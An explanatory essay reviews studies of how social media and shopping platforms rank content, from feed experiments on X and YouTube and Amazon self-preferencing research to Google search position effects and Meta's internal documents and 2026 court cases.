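Switching between feeds changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed on X, used a language model to score each political post, and reordered the posts. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship.

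The experiment ran in the summer before the 2024 US election, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days of ordinary feeds, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week and added extra hostile posts to others'. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds the extension left in their original order. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on the 100-degree scale, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-run trend in American opinion.

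The two treatments had opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. Most participants didn't notice any effect on their feeds, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the sizes of the effects are hard to reconcile. Removing 91 per cent of hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding 23 per cent. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because the researchers matched them to each user's politics, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

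In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling angrier and sadder when they saw more hostile posts. Those differences had disappeared by the final survey a day after the experiment, but the difference in warmth remained. Nobody measured whether it lasted longer.

The results show that changing a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. They don't show that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile, because the comparison was with X's ordinary feed, not with a feed that had no algorithm. A year earlier, Gauthier and colleagues had compared X's algorithmic feed with one that had no algorithm and found no change in affective polarisation. The two feeds may have differed too little in hostile posts to matter, or something else in the algorithmic feed, such as its greater share of entertainment, may have offset the effect of those posts.

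Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people liked or reshared posts, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostility at little cost to its business. The evidence for this is weak. People shown extra hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 per cent in their comparison group. Since even this twofold difference was not statistically significant, the study can't rule out a cost that a company would care about.

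### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers toward ever more extreme videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. They built a site that resembled YouTube and used videos and recommendations collected from YouTube.

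In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations. For half the participants, two recommendations agreed with the video just watched and two disagreed. For the other half, three agreed and one disagreed.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched by about as much as random clicking would. Someone clicking at random from balanced recommendations would pick a video on the opening video's side 50 per cent of the time. With slanted recommendations, the chance is 75 per cent on the first choice, then 62.5, 56 and 53, because picking a video from the other side makes the next recommendations lean that way. The average over the four choices is about 62 per cent, 12 points higher than with balanced recommendations. Conservative viewers moved 12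 points toward conservative videos, and liberal viewers moved 6 points toward liberal ones.

Opinions changed little. The experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. Giving moderates a liberal or a conservative opening video did change their opinions, which shows that the method could detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, which also had little effect on opinions.

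Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which is long for a laboratory study of persuasion but short compared with months of viewing. Liu and colleagues don't rule out slow effects or effects on a small group of susceptible people. The experiment on X lasted seven weeks, and participants could follow new accounts, so the two results are compatible.

Bots can measure recommendations over longer histories, but they can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 new accounts, divided equally among six political groups from far left to far right, and recorded what YouTube recommended as they watched. The lean is in the opposite direction from the one on X. But a lean in recommendations doesn't establish an effect on viewers, because it doesn't show what they would have watched otherwise. The bots that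 replayed real users' histories were an attempt to supply that comparison.

In a second experiment, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* tested how long past viewing affects recommendations. Bots with a history of far-right viewing switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with longer histories. On X, followed accounts stay on a user's list even if the user stops engaging with them. This is another reason to expect an algorithm's effects to outlast it more on X than on YouTube, at least for viewers who change what they watch, as the bots did.

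### What people engage with and what they say they want

If a feed optimised for engagement contains more hostility than its users want, the hostility may be a side effect of the objective. The first test for side effects drew on the audit of Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which recruited 806 users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of them in random order, without knowing which feed each had come from.

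The algorithm's tweets were angrier and more partisan than those in the chronological feed. Its political tweets made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). In the company's own tests, the algorithm also increased the time people spent on Twitter. It seems to have been better at finding political tweets that hold people's attention than at finding ones they were glad to see.

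The alternative ranking was based on what users said they wanted, and showed each person the ten tweets they had rated highest. It reduced hostility almost entirely by showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either party did not differ significantly between the two rankings.

That may be due more to the pool of tweets than to users' wishes. The alternative feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

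Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

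Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values. Replies followed this pattern much less, and Democrats' replies tended to go to posts that conflicted with their values, perhaps because people reply to argue. Only 6.8 per cent of recorded reactions were replies, but the code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, if 7 of every 100 reactions were replies and the rest were likes, the replies would contribute 189 points to the ranking and the likes 93.

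A user who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it and argue with those, which leads the system to show still more. The evidence for this loop is only suggestive, since the data on personal engagement include just 961 reactions from 149 people. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it causally. Such a test could lower the weight on replies for a random group of users, but only X can run it.

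### Impulse and considered choice

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how a provider can go wrong by treating engagement as a sign of what people want. They compare the provider to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped that somebody would take the bowl away.

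In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to open the app and judges whether the visit was worthwhile. After each item, there is a chance *p* that it hooks the impulsive side and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The considered side can decide to leave only when this doesn't happen.

Suppose that the considered side stays interested for five items on average. Each of those items is worth 2 to the user, and spending the same time elsewhere would be worth 1, so the visit brings a net gain of 5. Once interest runs out, further items are worth nothing and each costs the user 1 in lost time. The average number of these unwanted items is *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives:

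items per visit = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = 5 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

| Chance that an item hooks the user | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More than 0.83 | 0 | 0 (the user stops visiting) |

When a provider makes its content more compulsive, visits grow from five items to nine, but their value to the user falls by four-fifths. The user then suddenly quits, although every earlier measurement had been encouraging. If the provider had instead made the content interesting for longer, with no compulsive pull, visits could also have grown to nine items, and their value would have risen to 9. Visits are equally long in both cases, so the provider can't tell from their length which change it has made.

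Compulsive content can benefit users in this model. Suppose that more compulsive items are also more enjoyable, so that each is worth 2 + 0.8*p*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 now increases the value of a visit from 5 to 6, but raising it further to 0.8 reduces the value to 4.2. Engagement rises throughout, so it is a good guide to the value of a visit only at first.

The model assumes that users have these two sides, and the numbers here are invented. But it fits the finding that Twitter's algorithm held people's attention with political tweets they didn't want. It also suggests that a provider should ask people afterwards whether a visit was worthwhile, which would distinguish the two nine-item visits. Counting how often people return might not, because in the model they keep coming back until the value of a visit falls below zero.

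### Why these experiments can't establish intent

Gauthier and colleagues randomised which feed people used, so their experiment can't show why X ranked posts as it did. It took place after Elon Musk had bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump, so readers may suspect that he wanted the result. The algorithm would produce the same result if it favoured popular posts and conservative posts attracted more engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in opinions may be a by-product of competing for attention. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a tilt toward right-wing content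 in Twitter's algorithm well before Musk bought the company. His preferences therefore aren't needed to explain the tilt, although the company could have increased it later.

Outsiders can check whether engagement is enough to explain a partisan tilt. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used bots to record TikTok's recommendations, then compared their partisan lean with the lean they would have had if they had depended only on visible measures such as views, likes, comments and shares. Any tilt beyond that would be a reason for suspicion, but it could also come from signals that outsiders can't see, such as how long each person watched. Finding no extra tilt wouldn't clear the provider either, because a company that knew one party's supporters replied more often could give replies more weight in order to favor that party.

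In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a provider that cares only about its users' welfare but measures it by engagement chooses the same content as one that wants only their time. No experiment on the users could therefore tell the two providers apart. Distinguishing them would require evidence of what the people who set the objective knew and wanted, such as internal documents.

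## Measurements of ranking in the platform's own commercial interest

Outsiders can check whether a platform ranks items to increase its profit, even without its internal documents. Commercial steering requires that the platform can change what people choose by changing what it displays, and that it uses this ability to earn more. A search engine could strongly influence where people click and still rank everything by relevance, while a shop could put its own batteries at the top of every page and sell no more of them because customers scroll down to the brand they came for.

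### How far a platform can move choices

Performative power is a measure of the ability alone. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as:

performative power = max over *f* of { average over users *u* of E[dist(z(*u*), z_f(*u*))] }

Here z(*u*) is what a user does now, and z_f(*u*) is what the same user would do if the platform took action *f*, such as changing its ranking. The distance, dist, measures how different the two are, and E averages over chance. The maximum is over every action the platform could take.

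An investigator measuring performative power has to choose whose behaviour to measure, and which behaviour. For a video service, this could be the minutes viewers spend on radical content or the length of the videos creators make. The service might have a lot of power over one and little over the other, so readers can't interpret a figure for performative power unless they know which behaviour it covers.

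Competition authorities usually start by defining a market, then measure a firm's share of it or its ability to raise prices. That is difficult when a service is free to viewers and earns its money from advertisers. Performative power avoids this problem because it depends only on how people respond, but it still reflects competition. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, a firm's power is limited by how much better its service is than the alternatives, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can have no power.

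Finding the maximum exactly would mean testing every possible algorithm. But the maximum is at least as large as the effect of any single action, so the effect of one action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues use a swap of the top two items on every user's page.

In an invented example, a user clicks on the first item 30 per cent of the time, the second 10 per cent, and nothing 60 per cent. After the swap, the user clicks on the former top item 15 per cent of the time, the other item 22 per cent, and nothing 63 per cent. The distance is the sum of the three changes, 15 + 12 + 3 = 30 percentage points. Counting only the former top item's loss of 15 points therefore understates the distance. The position effect is this loss averaged over all users, and performative power must be at least as large. The proof assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person clicks on,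 which could fail if people send each other links.

Researchers had already measured many position effects for other reasons. In search advertising, a 2015 study by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam compared advertisements whose ranking scores had just won them the first slot with others that had just missed it. Advertisements in the second slot averaged 0.0233 clicks each time they appeared, and the first slot added 0.0048, an increase of 21 per cent.

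Hardt and colleagues conclude that the firm can substantially shape which advertisements people click on. The effect in absolute terms is about five extra clicks per thousand impressions. The comparison involved advertisements with nearly equal scores, so swapping a strong one with a weak one might have a different effect. Hardt and colleagues regard high performative power as a reason to investigate a firm, but showing that the firm harms its users takes further argument.

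### Rearranging Google's results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured position effects on Google without Google's cooperation. For the study, 85 volunteers installed Powermeter, a browser extension the researchers had built. Whenever a volunteer searched, the extension hid the results page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied one of seven arrangements, chosen at random. One arrangement was Google's own. The others swapped two of the ordinary results, hid the advertisements and shopping boxes (panels of pictured products), or did both. If a volunteer repeated a search, the extension used the same arrangement.

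The volunteers made about 57,000 clicks in five months, almost all of them on Google. The researchers discarded the data from each volunteer's first four days, when they might have been more conscious of taking part.

Moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent. The paper's summary gives the loss as 42 per cent, although these rounded shares imply 44. Moving the top result down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, well over half of its clicks. The second result lost 39 per cent of its clicks when it moved to third.

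Whichever result was at the top got the most clicks, so someone with click records from only one arrangement could conclude that its order was right. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the arrangements as close to performatively stable. Google's order did contain information about relevance, because its first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did when the extension put them there.

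Advertisements and shopping boxes also take clicks from the ordinary results. The extension could hide these elements but not add them, so the researchers measured their effect by comparing pages where it left them in place with pages where it hid them. The figures below cover only searches for which Google displayed a shopping box.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
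| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and advertisements, and move the result down one place | 66% |

The two kinds of change seem to act more or less independently. If adding the box and advertisements leaves the top result with 56 per cent of its clicks, and moving it down leaves it with 56 per cent of those, it ends up with 31 per cent, a loss of 69 per cent. But only 3.2 per cent of clicks, fewer than 2,000, came from searches with a shopping box, and these were spread over seven arrangements. The figures are therefore much less certain than the ones for reordering, and they don't apply to searches in general.

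The researchers approached the volunteers personally or by email, so the sample may not be typical. However, the European Commission had reported a loss of similar size in the United Kingdom for a result that moved down two places, so the effect is probably not limited to people the researchers knew.

A permanent change to the ranking might move fewer clicks than a temporary one. Early feedback suggested that the volunteers didn't notice the rearrangements, which were small and varied from one search to the next. People who kept finding a worse result at the top might learn to scroll past it or switch to another search engine. An experiment on Bing from the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users reacted to the drop in quality.

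### The Google Shopping case

The Commission investigated how Google treated comparison shopping services, which let people compare products and prices from different shops. Google ran its own service and ranked rival services in its search results. As Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the case, an update to Google's search algorithm moved rivals down the results, often by several places. Google also displayed its own service in prominent boxes that rivals could not use. In 2017, the Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for abusing Google's dominance as a search engine. Google appealed, arguing in part that the Commission's analysis contained methodological errors, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2024.

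Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use their results to estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80 per cent of the visitors other sites send to the rival come from Google, and that 70 per cent of those arrive while the rival is one of the top two results. The first figure resembles one in the Commission's decision, while the second is only an illustration. They take the 66 per cent loss for the top result, assume that the loss in second place is a fifth smaller, and cautiously use the smaller loss for both:

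0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

Google could then redirect about 30 per cent of this traffic. But the 66 per cent includes the effect of advertisements, and the investigation was about the demotion of rivals and the boxes. The figure for boxes alone is 53 per cent, which lowers the share of traffic Google could redirect to about 24 per cent.

Self-preferencing means ranking one's own products above competitors' comparable products, so proving it requires evidence that the platform treated the two differently. Neither number provides that evidence, since the sites would have lost just as many clicks if Google had moved them down because their pages were poor.

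### When Amazon runs out of stock

The best evidence of this kind comes from products that Amazon and independent sellers both offer. A product page on Amazon may recommend up to two other products under the heading "Frequently Bought Together". Amazon chooses them, and sellers can't pay to be included. But Amazon is also a retailer, and it earns more when shoppers buy from it than from an independent seller, who pays it a commission of around 15 per cent.

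Chen and Tsai give an example of how this could distort recommendations. Two products each have a profit margin of $10. Amazon and other sellers both offer the first, and Amazon gets about 70 per cent of the margin on average. Only independent sellers offer the second, so Amazon gets 15 per cent. Shoppers buy the first product 5 per cent of the time when Amazon recommends it, so each recommendation earns Amazon an average of 0.05 × 0.70 × $10 = 35 cents. They buy the second 20 per cent of the time when Amazon recommends it, which earns Amazon 0.20 × 0.15 × $10 = 30 cents. Amazon therefore earns more by recommending the first product, even though shoppers are four times as likely to buy the second.

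Chen and Tsai recorded these recommendations for 6.7 million products, five times between December 2019 and February 2020. Among the most popular tenth of products, those that Amazon sold averaged 7.2 recommendations from other pages, while those sold only by others averaged 3.8. But Amazon might have chosen to stock the products that people like to buy with other things.

To rule this out, the researchers looked at times when Amazon temporarily ran out of a product that independent sellers still had. The product's page stayed the same, and recommendations still linked to it. Among pairs of products where one page had recommended the other at least once, the recommendation was about 8 percentage points less likely to appear while Amazon was out of the recommended product.

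Chen and Tsai checked several innocent explanations for the fall:

| Explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon stocks better products | Compare each product only with itself | The 8-point fall is from this comparison |
| The price went up | Adjust for daily prices, then add an imaginary $37.87 for shipping while Amazon is out of stock | The fall remains |
| The product became less popular | Adjust for daily sales rank, then pretend sales were twice as high while Amazon had stock | The fall remains |
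| Shoppers prefer Amazon's delivery | Look at products with an independent seller whose orders Amazon ships | A fall of 6.5 points |
| The two products no longer went together | See whether a product's own page recommends less when Amazon runs out of that product | A change of 0.1 points |
| Losing any seller has this effect | See what happens when independent sellers come and go | Almost no change |

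The stockouts themselves seem to have been close to accidental, since prices and sales were fairly steady beforehand.

One remaining possibility is that shoppers trust Amazon more than other sellers, for example to send a genuine product or accept a return, even when Amazon ships those sellers' orders. A system designed only to please shoppers might then recommend a product less when Amazon could no longer supply it.

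The fall could also have a technical cause. Shoppers can add the recommended products to their basket with one click, so Amazon might drop a product if none of the remaining sellers was suitable as the default. But such a rule should apply on every page, and Chen and Tsai found no fall on pages that never filled both of their recommendation slots. They interpret this as a sign of the profit motive, because recommendations on those pages had no detectable connection with sales, so Amazon had little to gain from them. The fall was also larger on the pages of popular products and in categories where recommendations seemed to increase sales more.

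If Amazon favours the products it sells, products sold only by independent sellers should need to be better matches to be recommended. Chen and Tsai tested this by measuring how much more closely the sales of two products moved together when Amazon recommended one on the other's page. On pages for products sold only by independent sellers, this effect was about 50 per cent larger when the recommended product was also sold only by independent sellers than when Amazon sold it. On pages for products that Amazon sold, the difference was nearly 85 per cent. This evidence is weaker than the stockout result because it compares different products, and sales can move together without the recommendation causing either purchase.

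Chen and Tsai point out that Amazon's software could have come to favour the company's products without anyone deciding that it should. Managers may have made profit part of the software's goal, and data scientists may have picked whichever version scored best against that goal.

The stockout method can't test how Amazon treats its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, because nobody else sells them, so when Amazon runs out there is nothing left to recommend. Much of the argument about self-preferencing concerns these brands, although they made up only about 1 per cent of Amazon's own retail sales.

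### Amazon's brands in search results

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recorded what 184 frequent Amazon shoppers saw in 3,019 searches. Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared about 6 places higher than other products on average. The gap shrank to 3.8 places after the researchers adjusted for price, customer ratings, delivery and how well the product's title matched the search. By comparison, sponsored products appeared about 6.6 places higher than similar unsponsored ones. Well-known brands such as Duracell had no significant advantage as a group, which makes it less likely that Amazon's brands ranked higher just because shoppers recognised them.

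Amazon can see how often people click on or buy each product, but the researchers couldn't. If shoppers buy an unusually large number of Amazon's batteries, a system that ranks products by expected sales will put those batteries near the top. The 3.8-place difference may therefore overstate favouritism.

Estimates that adjust for the number of customer ratings may also understate Amazon's favouritism towards its own brands. In searches that included those brands, their products had 20,134 ratings on average, compared with 7,644 for other products. A product near the top of the page sells more and collects more ratings, which can help keep it there. If favouritism first put Amazon's products near the top, adjusting for ratings counts the effects of that favouritism as merit.

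Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, tried to address the problem of merit that researchers can't observe by looking for sudden changes in ranking. Shoppers' opinion of a brand usually changes slowly, so an abrupt shift in its ranking probably means the platform has begun to treat it differently.

The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from ranking their own products more favourably than other companies' similar products. The European Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper on 6 September 2023 and gave it six months to comply. Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites from June 2023 to March 2024, and collected more than 8 million listings with complete data. Until the end of October 2023, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places better than their price, ratings and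 a few other features would predict. The advantage then fell abruptly to about 20 places and stayed there, while the rankings of other common brands hardly changed.

In March 2024, Amazon reported that its ranking processes "operate in an unbiased manner". Waldfogel argues that if this was true, the larger advantage Amazon's brands had the previous summer must have been self-preferencing. The argument is strong if shoppers' opinions and the range of products on sale stayed roughly the same, but the range may have changed. The share of listings belonging to Amazon's brands fell by about a third, while the same product in the same search and on the same site moved down only about two places. Most of the change therefore came from changes in which Amazon products appeared. Amazon may have stopped displaying some of them in these searches or stopped selling them. Checking whether the missing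 products were still on sale would help to distinguish these explanations.

It is also uncertain how much of the change the EU law caused. The overall advantage fell by about as much outside the EU as inside it. For individual products, the drop was 2.7 places outside the EU and only about 0.7 inside, whereas one would expect a larger drop inside the EU if Amazon had adjusted its rankings only where the law required it. Amazon may have made one change worldwide, and it was also facing legal pressure in the United States at the time.

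Waldfogel's estimates of Amazon's advantage are much larger than the 3.8 places that Farronato and colleagues found. His searches returned about 150 listings, roughly twice as many as theirs, so differences in rank could be larger. He also adjusted for fewer features and chose common search terms instead of recording people's actual searches. The estimated advantage depends so much on these choices that its change over time is more informative than its size.

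### What shoppers lose without Amazon's brands

Shops sold their own brands long before Amazon, and often gave them good positions on the shelf. Own brands account for almost 20 per cent of products sold in physical shops. They can be cheaper and put pressure on other sellers' prices, and some people prefer them. If enough shoppers want Amazon's brands, putting them near the top of the page may save shoppers time.

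Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested what shoppers would lose if Amazon's own brands disappeared. They randomly divided frequent Amazon shoppers into three groups and gave them all a browser extension. The extension removed Amazon's brands from search results and most other parts of the site for one group, removed the same number of products at random for another, and left the site unchanged for the third. Then 1,579 people each chose six products, such as paper towels, batteries and socks. One in three received one of their choices plus the difference between its price and $50, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully.

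In categories where Amazon had its own brands, those brands made up 9 per cent of the products people chose on the unaltered site. Hiding them cut this to 2 per cent. People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and the same average rating of 4.6 stars. They searched no more than the others did, and they didn't use rival shopping sites more over the next eight weeks. The one large difference was that the products they chose had fewer customer ratings, about 19,000 on average compared with 28,000. This could mean that the substitutes were worse, or just that fewer people had seen them.

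The researchers modelled how shoppers choose and how sellers set prices. They estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay, by 5.4 per cent, or 17 cents per search. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices.

The model assumes that every product has some special appeal to some shoppers, so removing any product counts as a loss, even when shoppers find very similar substitutes. Removing Amazon's brands reduces consumer surplus by 5.4 per cent in the model, and removing the same number of products at random reduces it by 3.0 per cent, so just under half of the loss is particular to Amazon's brands. That share also depends on assumptions. For example, the experiment didn't vary prices, so the researchers had to set shoppers' sensitivity to price using outside data on sellers'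 margins.

Ranking Amazon's brands fairly would be a much smaller change than removing them, and the same model can estimate its effect. In the new data, the brands still ranked about six places above similar products, or about five after the researchers adjusted for hidden appeal inferred from people's choices. In the model, moving the brands down six places reduced consumer surplus by 0.3 per cent, because the extra searching by shoppers who liked them slightly outweighed the benefit to everyone else.

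If the model is right, Amazon could be ranking its own brands higher than they deserve without harming shoppers much in the short run. Amazon would still be steering shoppers for commercial gain, which could hurt sellers whose products are pushed down. Farronato and colleagues note that their model leaves out new products and changes in quality, so it can't show whether shoppers would eventually suffer because rival sellers gave up or stopped improving their products.

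The experiment also gives some evidence that Amazon, like Google, can get a product more customers by ranking it higher. Hiding some products moved others up the page, which let the researchers separate the effect of a product's position from that of its appeal. They estimate that position itself accounts for about half of the link between high rank and being chosen.

One of the three researchers, Andrey Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025. According to the paper, the team had completed the research and analysis before he joined. A randomised experiment would depend less on the model if it showed some people Amazon's brands lower down the page and later asked them to rate what they had bought.

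### Other ways to profit from a ranking

A platform can profit from ranking in ways other than selling its own products. A study that tests only for favouritism toward the platform's own brands can miss the other commercial objectives on Franck and Peitz's list, or even count their effects on ranking as merit.

In Waldfogel's data, Amazon products eligible for Prime ranked slightly higher than similar products that weren't. A ranking designed only to serve shoppers might also favour these products, because Prime members get fast, free delivery on them. But ranking them higher also makes membership more valuable and keeps people coming back to Amazon. Researchers who adjust for Prime eligibility before measuring favouritism count none of this advantage as favouritism. The same problem arises when a platform ranks nearby stock higher, because doing so both cuts its costs and gets the parcel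 to the buyer sooner.

There is more evidence that Netflix and Spotify influence what people watch and listen to than that they steer people toward what is most profitable. Chen and Tsai cite a 2016 figure that four in five films watched on Netflix came through recommendations. That figure includes films people would have found anyway, as with the "convenience clicks" on Amazon, so it doesn't measure performative power. Neither the Netflix nor the Spotify experiment described earlier compared titles by what they cost or earned the company. Chen and Tsai also cite research by Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel on how Spotify's playlists affect demand for music, but even a large effect on demand wouldn't show whether Spotify picked the songs for profit.

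A test like the stockout study would need a service's profit from a song or film to change while the song or film stayed the same. Suppose a record company agreed to accept lower royalties on half of its songs, chosen at random. If those songs appeared more often in the service's playlists than the other half, the service would be favouring cheaper music. Outsiders would struggle to find such a case because royalty terms are usually private, but the service could easily run the comparison.

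Even clear evidence of favouritism would not show how much it harms users. Franck and Peitz's comparison with an independent adviser suggests a way to measure that harm. A platform could give a random half of its shoppers a ranking made without information about what each product earns the platform, then compare the prices each group paid, their returns and their satisfaction some weeks later. If shoppers with the ordinary ranking paid more for products they liked no better, the use of that information would be harming them.

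Waldfogel describes another approach, which he developed with Imke Reimers. They ask whether a different ranking could make buyers better off without making sellers worse off, or the other way round. Suppose swapping two products would make buyers $2 better off and raise sellers' profit by $1. A platform that kept the original order couldn't justify it as a compromise between buyers and sellers. The method requires data on how each ranking affects each product's sales, which platforms generally don't share.

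## Internal documents and court records on what providers intended

Leaks and lawsuits sometimes reveal emails, presentations and research that a company never meant to publish. Unlike data on clicks and purchases, these records can show what a provider intended and what it knew about the results. But somebody chose which ones to release, and often no court has tested the accusations that accompany them.

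### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour posts that it expected to prompt discussion among friends and relatives, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the change would be good for users' well-being and that he expected it to reduce the time people spent on the site.

In 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported on them, found that staff had also hoped to reverse a fall in comments and other engagement. The company's researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Political parties in Europe had told Facebook that they were posting more attacks because attacks now did better.

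These warnings show that Facebook knew about the side effect, but they don't show that Facebook wanted it. How the company responded to possible remedies is better evidence of its intent. According to the Journal, staff proposed in 2020 to stop boosting posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of resharing. Facebook had already done this for political and health posts, but Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it if engagement would suffer. This suggests that Facebook would have preferred less outrage but was unwilling to give up much engagement to reduce it.

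Facebook replied that people will exploit any ranking system, that it had a team working on the problem, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the company existed.

The disclosures also covered Instagram, which the same company, now called Meta, also owns. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, write that the newspaper reports found the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. State attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued Meta in 2023.

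### Goals for time spent

The first lawsuit over addictive design to reach a jury was a private one, in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley in court, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Zuckerberg about internal Meta documents.

Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports that Lanier showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time people spent by 12 per cent over the next year. Zuckerberg answered that the company no longer has such goals. According to the Daily Journal, Lanier also showed the jury later "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable.

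Other documents concerned children below Instagram's minimum age of 13. The radio station WYSU (2026) describes a 2015 estimate that 30 per cent of Americans aged 10 to 12 were using Instagram, and a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on it. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes another document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

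The 12 per cent goal is direct evidence that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted people to use its products more. It does not show whether he wanted to achieve this by making the products more interesting or harder to put down. In his defence, Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. One possible answer is that they use it on impulse, as users can in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

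The milestones are harder to interpret because a figure of 46 minutes could be a target that teams had to meet, a forecast for planning, or both.

Lanier picked these documents to win a case, and any large company's files contain something embarrassing. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that Lanier showed the jury an internal remark that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". Whoever wrote that was criticising the system, perhaps hoping to change it. A numerical goal with a deadline, set by someone with the power to enforce it, is much better evidence of what the company intended. A complete set of goal-setting documents for one product over several years, including any in which the company gave up engagement for something else, would be better still.

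### What the courts have decided

In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, negligent. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that jurors decided both companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them, and failed to give adequate warning. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed, but the verdict required only nine to agree.

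Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so it doesn't require an intention to harm. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find malice, oppression or fraud. Malice in California law can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so even this finding doesn't establish that the companies wanted to hurt children.

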